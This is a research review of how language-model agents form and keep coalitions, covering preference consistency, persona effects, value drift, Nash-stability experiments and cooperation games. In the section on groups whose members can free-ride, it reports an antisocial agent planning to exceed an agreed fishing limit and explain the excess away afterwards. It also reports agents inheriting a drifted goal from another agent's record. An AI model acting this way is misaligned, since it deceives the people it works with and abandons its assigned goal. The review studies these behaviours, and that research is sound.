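*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas such as animals and public policy. On average, a single ranking predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But according to Wang and colleagues, using these preferences as incentives in the same study didn't reliably improve the models' work. An agent's stated preference for a team might likewise have little effect on what it does to join or stay in it.

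Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If a single noisy ranking produces these choices, the model should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. This holds for a broad class of statistical models, including Mazeika's when all outcomes have the same variance.

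Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. All violated the condition more than sampling noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. In one set of dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

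This is consistent with the 94% accuracy, because a ranking can predict most of a model's choices correctly and still get the probabilities wrong. A test with enough answers will detect those errors.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and draws one of them each time it answers. The number of rankings needed varied widely. One was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

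A partition that is Nash-stable for agents' average values can still break up if their rankings vary. In the four-agent example with two pairs, suppose that one time in five agent 1 values agents 3 and 4 at 2 each instead of 1. Joining them is then worth 4, more than the 3 it gets from agent 2. On average, joining them is worth 2.4, so the pairs are Nash-stable for the average values. But if agent 1 draws a new ranking each round, the chance that it stays with agent 2 through ten rounds is 11%.

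Numerical values may be harder to obtain than rankings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the judgments. Although the models were estimating a person's preferences rather than reporting their own, a platform that asks agents to rate their teammates numerically should check the ratings for the same kind of consistency before calculating a margin from them.

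### System prompts and personas

Giving a model a persona can change its preferences far more than rewording the prompt does. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose when prompted with different personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so the assistant's ranking is almost useless for predicting what the same model will choose as the evil persona.

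Mazeika and colleagues saw something similar when they told a model to answer as various politicians. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's.

A designer may not be able to give an agent whatever preferences they choose by describing them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently did so for Claude models.

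In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on medical diagnoses. They inferred from each model's decisions how it weighed missed illnesses against false alarms. The decisions were fairly consistent with these weights, but all the models had trouble describing their weights accurately or adopting weights specified in the prompt.

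This is a problem for schemes that use payments to create symmetry, as Hasan's does. If an agent doesn't follow the payoffs in its prompt, it isn't playing the symmetric game that the scheme specifies.

### Long conversations

A prompt's influence can also fade. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), models were told at the start of a 100-turn conversation to express a certain level of benevolence, but they gradually drifted back towards neutral. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed values strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, even when nobody was trying to steer them.

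*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from a user's instructions levelled off over a conversation, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. The margin rule requires a limit on drift, although these experiments didn't measure drift in units of value for a teammate.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open-weight models and found that they moved away from their usual assistant persona most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. They generally kept that persona in conversations about coding, which fits Mazeika's result with software logs and is encouraging for agents that do technical work.

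*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of agents and, by its strict measure, found value drift in only 1.9% of personas run on GPT-4o and 6.4% of those run on the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. But the study compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two, which makes late changes harder to detect.

Other agents can influence a model's goals more than time does. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their goal under pressure, but they often strayed from it when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had strayed.

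### Which shifts are random

A platform can reduce random errors in an agent's stated preferences by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. If the agent gives its true preference 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine answers will be right 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't fix systematic shifts, where the prompt pushes every answer in the same direction.

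Repeating a test seems to change the results little in most cases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed experiments in which models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. When researchers had run the same test more than once, the share of choices going to the model's text typically differed by about 1 percentage point between runs, and the largest difference was 16 points.

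The order of the descriptions had a much larger effect. It decided the choice for 40% of the items in the typical run and 84% in the most extreme run. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first description 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose the second about 90% of the time in another.

| Source of the shift | Kind | What a platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the same prompt again | Random | Ask several times |
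| Order of the options | Systematic | Ask in both orders |
| Neutral option, or reasons before the answer | Systematic | Use the format in which the agent will actually choose |
| Persona or assigned identity | Systematic | Measure again after each change |
| Fading of an earlier prompt | Systematic | Repeat the prompt, or measure late in the conversation |
| Several rankings in one model | Random from one answer to the next, but with a pattern | Record how often each choice occurs, not just the majority |

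Asking an agent to compare teams in both orders corrects the platform's estimate of its preferences, but it doesn't change how the agent behaves. An agent that tends to choose the first team on a list may still move whenever the list changes.

### Preferences about partners

The experiments that come closest to measuring the values $v_i(j)$ that agents place on one another look at models' attitudes to other models' names and writing, not their choice of teammates.

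Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In one task, a model paired positive and negative words with the names of two models. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. It favoured GPT in 94% of pairings when one line in the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini.

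The effect was weaker in practical decisions, such as rating job candidates who had praised one of the models, or rating software that ran on one. The models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and telling them to be neutral barely changed this.

This kind of favouritism could help stability because it may be roughly symmetric. Two agents that both believe they are ChatGPT would each have a reason to favour the other. But its strength may differ between models. In the practical decisions, GPT-4o favoured the option linked to its assigned identity in all 12 tests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 8 of 12.

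*AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models mostly preferred product and paper descriptions written by a model to those written by a person. Żatuchin used data from this research to test whether models also favour their own writing. The data covered 21,828 valid trials in which five models judged texts written by the same five models. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero.

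The models instead had similar preferences. All of them preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human-written ones, between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin found a larger own-model advantage, of about 15 points, in an earlier experiment where four models chose between texts to answer a question. But the models may have chosen their own texts because the content matched the answers they would have given anyway, rather than because they preferred their own writing.

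(A general liking for AI isn't the same as a liking for an AI partner. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models recommend AI as a field and overestimate salaries in it, which says little about whom they would choose to work with.)

If models judged partners as they judge texts, $v_i(j)$ would depend mostly on $j$. In the simplest case, every agent values agent $j$ at the same number $q_j$. These values aren't symmetric unless all agents are equally good, because a weak agent values a strong one more than the strong one values it.

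If all the $q_j$ are positive, multiplying agent $i$'s values by $q_i$ gives

$$q_i \, v_i(j) = q_i q_j = q_j \, v_j(i)$$

The rescaled values are symmetric, so a Nash-stable partition exists, even with limits on team size that no move may break.

The argument fails if $q_j$ is negative for some agents. Suppose it is 1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. Then Bob wants to join Alice, but Alice wants to be alone, so no partition is Nash-stable. Multiplying Bob's values by −1 would make the numbers symmetric but reverse his preferences. So whether a shared taste helps depends on whether agents prefer the weakest partner to no partner. Experiments that compare two texts can't show this.

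### The model or the prompted agent

The effects of personas and assigned identities suggest that the player in a hedonic game should be a model together with its prompt and context, not the model alone. In Lehr's experiments, GPT-4o's attitude towards Gemini is very clear when it is given an identity, but varies with that identity. Nine agents running on one model with different roles would then be nine players, each with its own preferences.

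Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign inside the models of preferences that all personas share, but they found that personas partly share an internal representation of preferences. A direction in Gemma's internal activity that tracked the assistant's preferences also influenced the choices of other personas. When the researchers shifted the activity along this direction, the chance that a persona chose a given task rose from about 5% to 95%. Personas therefore seem to share a way of representing what is good, though each persona helps determine which tasks count as good.

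Defining the player this way answers part of Khan's criticism. An agent that chooses differently as a hiring manager and as a career coach counts as two players with different preferences, and each can be consistent. But Chawla and colleagues found choices that fit no single ranking even with the prompt and order fixed, so even a fully specified agent may not have a single ranking.

Under this definition, a new system prompt creates a new player and therefore a new game, so a proof that a partition was Nash-stable in the old game no longer applies. The margin rule can extend the result if the new values are close to the old ones, but a change of persona that makes an agent dislike its current teammates will usually exceed any margin.

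Under a strict reading of this definition, an agent becomes a new player each time it reads a message, because the message changes its context. A stability result would then hold only until the next message. A useful definition has to treat agents with slightly different contexts as the same player. This is reasonable only if the platform has checked that such differences barely affect the agents' choices.

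Moving to another team can itself greatly change an agent's context. The agent may read the team's past discussions and, as in the stock-trading experiment, adopt the goals it finds there. It might then want to leave a team it had wanted to join. In that case, even an accurate measurement of its preferences before the move wouldn't show whether it will stay.

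## Experiments in which artificial agents form coalitions

Researchers have tested directly whether groups of agents settle into teams, which questionnaires about each agent's preferences cannot show. They first used simulated robots with programmed preferences, and later language models that judge each coalition for themselves. The robots always settle because their designers chose preferences that guarantee it. The language models' results are much harder to interpret.

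### Robots that prefer small teams

Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, gave a swarm of simulated robots preferences that always lead to a Nash-stable partition. Each robot chooses one task or stays idle. Its preferences depend on the task and on how many robots share it, but not on which robots they are. For any task, it never prefers a larger team to a smaller one. Robots can rank the tasks differently, for example because each prefers the ones nearby.

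Sharing a reward naturally produces this dislike of crowding. In one example, a task's total reward peaks at 60 when 15 robots work on it. If they share it equally, each gets 4 (ignoring travel costs), but a robot working alone would get about 10. Large teams form only because there are many more robots than tasks.

The proof adds robots one at a time to a partition that is already stable:

1. The new robot joins the team it likes best, which grows by one.
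2. If a member of that team now prefers another team, it leaves, and the first team returns to its old size.
3. The robot that left joins its new team, where it may push out another member in the same way.
4. A robot that has moved doesn't move again. It accepted its team at the larger size, and no other team has become smaller in the meantime.

Each robot therefore moves at most once after each arrival, so $n$ robots need at most

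$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

moves. For 320 robots, the largest swarm in the simulations, the limit is 51,360 moves, and the robots needed far fewer. The same argument shows that a swarm can absorb a newcomer quickly, since one arrival causes at most $n$ moves.

A Nash-stable partition can still divide the work badly. Jang and colleagues proved that its total payoff is at least half of the highest possible if adding a member never lowers a team's total payoff. In simulations with 12 robots and 3 tasks, the total payoff was almost always close to the highest possible.

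Some tasks need a minimum number of robots, so no robot has a reason to join first. The designers solve this by programming artificially high payoffs for joining a team that is still too small. This works because a robot follows the payoffs in its software, but the experiments on payoffs in prompts found that a language model may not follow the payoffs it is given.

### Learned negotiation and early language models

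Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error from rewards, so they don't need a designer to program their negotiating strategy. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained such agents on a game in which a team succeeds if its members' combined weight reaches a threshold. One agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every proposed member accepts, the agreement is binding and the game ends.

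The agents' shares came close to the Shapley value, a standard measure of how often a player's arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, for example, any two parties have a majority, so the Shapley value gives each party a third. The experiment doesn't test Nash stability in a hedonic game, because the agents could divide the reward as they liked and couldn't leave after agreeing.

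*Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied early language models, such as GPT-3.5, that wrote programs together as a project manager and four engineers. A matching algorithm chose partners whose actions the manager had predicted correctly, and it formed a new group when the predictions failed. On average, a group lasted between 3.4 and 4.0 of the five rounds. "Stable" here means that the manager's predictions stay accurate. This differs from Nash stability, because an agent may predict a bad partner's actions perfectly and still want to leave.

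### Six language-model agents in a hedonic game

Guo and colleagues tested Nash stability itself in April 2026. They used six agents, two running on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, based on benchmark questions. Agent 1, for example, scored 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76.

The value of a coalition $S$ is

$$v(S) = \phi(S) - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

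Here $\phi(S)$ is the average of the best member's scores for the three skills, and the second term is the coordination cost. Each member gets an equal share, $v(S)/|S|$.

In each episode, the agents had one question to answer and started from some partition. They said whether they wanted to stay or move, and one agent moved per round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. There were 400 episodes for each of six conditions, or 2,400 in total. Two conditions were simple baselines, in which agents joined coalitions at random or always went for the highest immediate payoff. The other four varied the prompt:

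- **Standard** asks for a preference directly.
- **Chain-of-thought** asks the model to reason step by step first.
- **Self-consistency** takes the majority answer from several chains of thought.
- **Coalition-of-Thought**, which is new, tells the model to list the members' capabilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each coalition's performance, consider coordination costs and then choose.

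| Prompt | Preference consistency | Nash-stable episodes | Average rounds | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.64 | 41.8% | 18.3 | 0.72 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.74 | 58.4% | 14.2 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 0.79 | 62.7% | 13.1 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 0.86 | 73.2% | 11.4 | 0.81 |

With 400 episodes per condition, the lead of 14.8 percentage points over chain-of-thought is very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps lowered stability the most, by 7.8 points. But every episode in the table used the same six agents with the same scores, so the results show how reliably the prompt works in only one game. Other games could give very different rates.

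Stability fell as the number of agents grew:

| Agents | Nash-stable episodes | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.3% | 7.2 |
| 6 | 73.2% | 11.4 |
| 8 | 64.8% | 18.7 |
| 10 | 57.2% | 28.3 |

If the 30-round limit also applied to episodes with ten agents, many of those episodes must have come close to it, so some of the decline may be due to a lack of time.

Stability also fell when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, consistency with the new prompt dropped from 0.86 to 0.51 and stability from 73.2% to 41.5%.

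Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency, and much less on whether agents judge coalitions correctly. Across five of the conditions, a straight line fits almost perfectly:

$$\text{stability} = 1.41 \times \text{consistency} - 0.48$$

The temperature results don't fit this line. At a temperature of 0.7, the new prompt had a consistency of 0.64, the same as the standard prompt at temperature 0. The line predicts 42% stability for both. The standard prompt reached 41.8%, but the new one reached 54.3%. At a temperature of 1, the line predicts 24%, far below the actual 41.5%. The new prompt must therefore help in some way other than by making answers more consistent.

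### Recalculating the payoffs

The paper prints its formula and all six agents' scores, so anyone can work out which partitions should be Nash-stable.

| Coalition size | Coordination cost | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.37 | At most 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.63 | At most 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.91 | Always negative |
| 6 | 1.54 | −0.13 |

Agent 1 gets about 0.57 alone, and no agent can get as much as 0.20 in any group. Every agent in a group would therefore gain by leaving, and the only Nash-stable partition is the one in which all six are alone. This partition has a large stability margin of about 0.34, yet the average coalition in the experiment had 2.1 members.

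Errors of judgement don't explain this well. Guo and colleagues call an agent's preferences ε-rational if the agent always chooses the better coalition when the payoffs differ by more than ε. They estimate ε at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. The payoff for being alone is more than 0.3 higher than for being in any group, so all six agents should recognize that being alone is better.

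They also describe a softer version, in which an agent chooses $S$ over $T$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i(S) - v_i(T))/\varepsilon}}$$

Here $v_i(S)$ is agent $i$'s payoff in $S$. Agent 1's best group is a pair with agent 4, where its payoff is 0.19. By this formula, agent 1 would still choose to leave that pair 93% of the time.

More likely, the agents didn't use the formula. The published prompt contains instructions to estimate performance and assess the overhead of communication, but it doesn't include the cost formula or a method for calculating payoffs. In one printed example, agent 1 considers leaving agent 2 to join agents 3, 5 and 6. It estimates its payoff at 0.14 if it stays and 0.13 if it moves, while the formula gives 0.18 and −0.04.

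This explanation isn't complete either. When the researchers raised the cost parameter from 0.10 to 0.20, the average coalition shrank from 2.4 members to 1.8. The cost must have affected the experiment in some way that the published prompt doesn't show.

The formula is a strange model of question answering because it makes agents who work together split their score as if it were money. The best pair has a combined skill of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for agent 1 alone, but each member would get only 0.375 even if the formula deducted nothing for coordination. Jang's robots also share rewards and prefer small teams, but they have to share tasks because tasks are scarce, whereas these six agents can all work alone on the same question.

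Equal sharing can also leave a game with no Nash-stable partition. Guo and colleagues show this with two agents and a single skill, on which the strong agent scores 1 and the weak one 0.4. Alone, they get 0.85 and 0.25. Together, they have a value of 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one then gains by leaving, so they repeat this run-and-chase cycle forever.

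### Stability by the agents' own answers

At the end of each episode, the researchers tested for Nash stability by asking every agent whether it preferred any other coalition, or being alone, to its own. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. A partition therefore counted as "stable" if the agents said they didn't want to leave their coalitions, even if the formula implied otherwise.

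This is a reasonable measure for predicting whether teams will last. But an agent that always prefers to stay where it is would pass the test in any partition. The published prompt always describes the current coalition first and lists it first among the possible answers. Since some models strongly favour the first option they see, part of the measured stability could come from this order. Repeating the test with the order swapped would show how much of the stability depends on it.

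The distinction also matters for newer models. Guo and colleagues expect better reasoning to make answers more consistent and coalitions more stable. But a more capable model that worked out the printed payoffs correctly would leave every team, producing perfect Nash stability without cooperation. Guo and colleagues left tests on newer models to future work, and nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

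### The two stability theorems

The paper's first theorem states that a Nash-stable partition exists, and that agents can find it quickly, under four conditions:

- **Value gap.** For each agent, any two coalitions have either the same payoff or payoffs that differ by at least δ.
- **Potential alignment.** Every move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all coalitions, which makes this total a potential function.
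- **Capability monotonicity.** Replacing a member with one that is at least as good at everything never lowers a coalition's value.
- **Accuracy.** The agents' ε is less than δ/2.

Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04. They acknowledge that their agents don't meet this condition, with ε between 0.14 and 0.22.

The first two conditions also fail with the printed scores. Agent 1 gets 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3, a difference of 0.003. The scores for all fifteen possible pairs are between 0.157 and 0.190, so requiring a gap of 0.08 would mean no agent could prefer one partner to another.

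Potential alignment fails when agents 3 and 6 are together and agent 1 is alone. If agent 6 leaves agent 3 to join agent 1, it gains about 0.002, but the total value falls by 0.007. The researchers report that they checked both conditions by computer, so they may have used numbers that differ from the printed ones.

Their second theorem is meant for realistic agents. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the agents end up in a Nash-stable partition:

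$$\Pr[\text{Nash-stable}] \ge p^{K} \cdot q^{M} \cdot \gamma$$

Here $p$ is the agents' consistency on $K$ close comparisons and $q$ is their consistency on $M$ easy ones. The last factor, γ, is the probability that agents with consistent answers reach a stable partition. With five close comparisons and ten easy ones, the calculation is

$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35$$

The observed 73.2% is well above this bound, which the researchers take as support for the theorem. But the 0.90 isn't a prediction. It is the share of episodes with consistent answers that did end in a stable partition. The theorem's own lower limit for γ is

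$$1 - e^{-\delta/\varepsilon}$$

With δ = 0.08 and an average ε of 0.17, this is 0.38, which reduces the bound from 35% to 14%. With the true gap of 0.003 or less, the bound is below 1%.

A bound this low is a poor guide to how often real agents will settle. Even with γ at 0.90, the same calculation gives 8% for the standard prompt, while the observed rate was 41.8%. One reason for the gap is that the researchers checked stability by majority vote. If an agent gives its usual answer 86% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time.

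The two-agent game also contradicts the theorem as stated. The theorem's only structural condition is capability monotonicity, which that game meets. If both agents always answer consistently and correctly, then $p$ and $q$ are 1 and ε is close to 0. The bound then approaches 100%, although the game has no Nash-stable partition. The proof avoids this problem by also assuming potential alignment, but the six-agent game doesn't meet that condition either.

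### The same percentages in a thesis

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, May 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports the same three stability rates as the paper (41.8%, 58.4% and 73.2%), but for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents rather than for six agents.

The paper's other results make it unlikely that both descriptions are right. It reports 82.3% for four agents and 64.8% for eight, and its rule of thumb for larger groups, $1.9/\sqrt{n}$, gives about 48% for sixteen. An equal mix of the three sizes would average about 65%. The 73.2% figure is best treated as provisional until this is resolved.

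The thesis also gives a different lower bound on the probability of stability:

$$1 - n\varepsilon - \eta$$

In this formula, ε is the probability that an agent makes a reasoning error, and η covers cases where the agents don't look far enough ahead. The thesis puts ε between 0.127 and 0.220, depending on the model. With eight agents, even the lowest ε gives a bound of $1 - 8 \times 0.127 = -0.016$ before subtracting η. Since a probability is never negative, the bound is uninformative for groups of 8 or 16. For four agents, the bound is at most 49%.

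### Language models that write or negotiate agreements

Language models can also help to form coalitions without being members. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates groups that unite around a sentence about how to deal with global warming. Each member has an ideal point in a space where similar sentences lie close together, and prefers sentences near that point. All members start alone. In each round, a mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise sentence, and members vote on it by a fixed rule. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

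A majority formed after an average of 4.8 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote ten candidate proposals and the program chose the one closest to the weighted average of the two coalitions' positions. This took 7.5 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote only one proposal per round, and 41.8 when the proposals were random sentences. A good mediator can therefore greatly speed up agreement, at least among simulated members whose preferences are available to it.

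Some runs did not end on their own, so the program stopped them after 10,000 rounds. This happened when members voted strictly by distance and could leave a coalition only if enough of its other members also approved the proposal.

Even when a run ended, the final partition may not be Nash-stable, because members compare a proposal with the status quo and ignore the text of their present coalition. Suppose a member's ideal is at distance 9 from the status quo, 1 from its coalition's text and 5 from the proposal. The member votes to move, although it prefers its present coalition. Briman and colleagues suggest that future work compare proposals with the current coalition.

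In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) had language models negotiate as political parties. They fine-tuned a separate version of Gemma 3 27B on each party's 2019 Flemish election manifesto, because ordinary models tend to drift towards neutral and agreeable positions. Three parties then negotiated an agreement on 22 policy topics. The largest party's model acted as the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks.

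The three parties ranked in the same order of influence on the final text in all three runs. This suggests that fine-tuning can give agents fairly steady positions, though three runs are very few. The parties were the ones that had formed the real government. The analysis traced which party each policy came from, but didn't test whether any party would rather have left the coalition.

### Many comparisons by copies of one model

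Checking 20 agents in five teams for Nash stability takes 100 comparisons. Even if every agent prefers to stay and each comparison is right 99% of the time, all 100 comparisons favour staying only 37% of the time.

To get all 100 comparisons right 95% of the time, each answer must be right 99.95% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers is enough, because it raises the accuracy of each comparison from 99% to about 99.97%.

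These calculations, like the bound in Guo and colleagues' second theorem, assume that errors are independent. Without that assumption, one can only add up the error probabilities. In their experiment, five close comparisons with a 14% error rate each and ten easy ones with 2% each add up to 90%. This guarantees only a 10% chance that all the answers are consistent and lowers the bound from 35% to 9%, even with γ at 0.90.

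Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same errors, which can make a partition look more stable. If all 100 answers were always right or wrong together, they would all be to stay 99% of the time. In the other 1%, every agent might try to move at once.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-Next-80B repeatedly made the same mistake. Copies of the model represented three groups, and each copy had to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly requested a plan, another chose a plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

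These were the payoffs in one of the games:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requester voted no because the offer would have left its group 9 points worse off, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have gotten 57 points by offering the other compromise.

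Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them in about 30 of the 60 games. The model did so in only 6. In the other 54, it offered a plan that would have made the requester lose points, and the requester vetoed it. Random, independent errors wouldn't produce such a one-sided result. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements rose from 6 to 31.

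The same model voted far more reliably than it proposed. Across both versions of these games, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requester rejected all 83 that would have hurt its group. Voting was the easier task, because the prompt showed voters their own payoffs from the offer and the fallback. Ali also chose this model partly because it had passed a test of such votes. Still, agents that see their payoffs may well answer more consistently than Guo's agents, which had to estimate them.

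In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, the voting rule strongly affected how many plans passed and who benefited. Ali had the model play 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 votes passed a plan, and each time two groups gained at the third's expense. Under unanimity, only two plans passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the third group, but in most games it also left all three with the fallback, even though every game included a plan that would have benefited all three.

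## Evidence on whether agents cooperate inside a stable coalition

Agents can stay in one coalition indefinitely without cooperating inside it, because even a badly functioning team can be better than being alone.

### Two defectors who stay together

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only agents, and whenever they share a coalition they play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent alone also gets 0.

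Alice gets more by defecting whatever Bob does: 5 instead of 3 if Bob cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Bob defects. Bob is in the same position, so in a single round both defect and get 1 each. Either would get 0 alone, so neither wants to leave, and the partition that puts them together is Nash-stable even though neither cooperates.

That partition is also Nash-stable if both cooperate, with a margin of 3 instead of 1. It is even Nash-stable if Alice cooperates and Bob exploits her, because she gets 0 whether she stays or leaves. A designer who knows only that the pair is stable can't tell which of these is happening.

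If being alone were worth 2, defectors would separate and cooperators would stay together, so a lasting pair would be evidence of cooperation. But even with this higher payoff, Alice and Bob would defect if they were together in a single round, so they would both end up alone.

Agents may cooperate within their coalitions and still get less than they would in a different partition. In the earlier four-agent example, each agent gets 3 in the two stable pairs and would get 5 in a group of four, but no agent gains by moving alone.

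The waste can be much greater with more agents. Suppose twenty agents form ten such pairs, and agents from different pairs value each other at 1. Each agent gets 3 and would get only 2 by joining another pair, so the partition is Nash-stable. If all twenty formed one coalition, each would get 3 + 18 = 21.

A core stability check would detect this waste but not the two defectors, because no group can offer either of them more than 1 as long as they expect each other to defect.

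### Groups whose members can free-ride

Researchers test whether agents cooperate by giving them games in which each agent gains by taking more, or contributing less, than is best for the group. In GovSim, an early simulation of this kind, language-model agents share a resource that they can exhaust. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports that all but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and that the highest survival rate was below 54%.

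Newer agents can sustain a shared resource, but one bad member can be enough to ruin it. In a fishing game from *Social Priors* (2026), researchers added a fifth agent, trained to be antisocial, to groups of four that had managed well on their own. None of these groups lasted the full 12 months. In one example, the antisocial agent planned to exceed the agreed limit slightly because it could explain away the excess afterwards.

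*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a hedonic game, because its agents could choose a group. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's common pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also pay to reward or punish each other.

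If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributes. An agent that ignores rewards and punishments therefore does best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens from the pool instead of keeping 20.

| Model | How often agents chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
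|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% |

At least in this game, how agents were grouped was a poor guide to how much they cooperated. With each of the first four models in the table, all seven agents were in the same group nearly all the time, but contributions ranged from 11.1 to 18.7 tokens across these models. The o3-mini agents never left the group with sanctions, but they mostly contributed a fixed amount, about half their tokens. The GPT-4o mini agents split between the two groups and still contributed more than the GPT-4o agents.

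Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models cooperate less than traditional ones. Later results suggest that reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game like the one above, and told each model to maximize its own points. In a single round, all the recent models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

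The instructions probably account for part of this, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't give their agents a goal. Models also differ greatly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), each of twelve models either cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma far more often than people, whose rates range from 20% to 50%, or didn't cooperate at all. A designer therefore has to measure cooperation for the particular model and prompt.

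### Keeping the same partner

Stability could still help indirectly, because agents that expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated interaction with several other arrangements. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
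|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for agents who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what agents do | 80% |

In theory, the last five arrangements can all sustain full cooperation among rational agents, so the differences come from how the models play. Keeping partners together worked roughly twice as well as changing them. In a simulated population where the highest-scoring models became more common, keeping partners together worked even better, achieving 99% of the possible gain.

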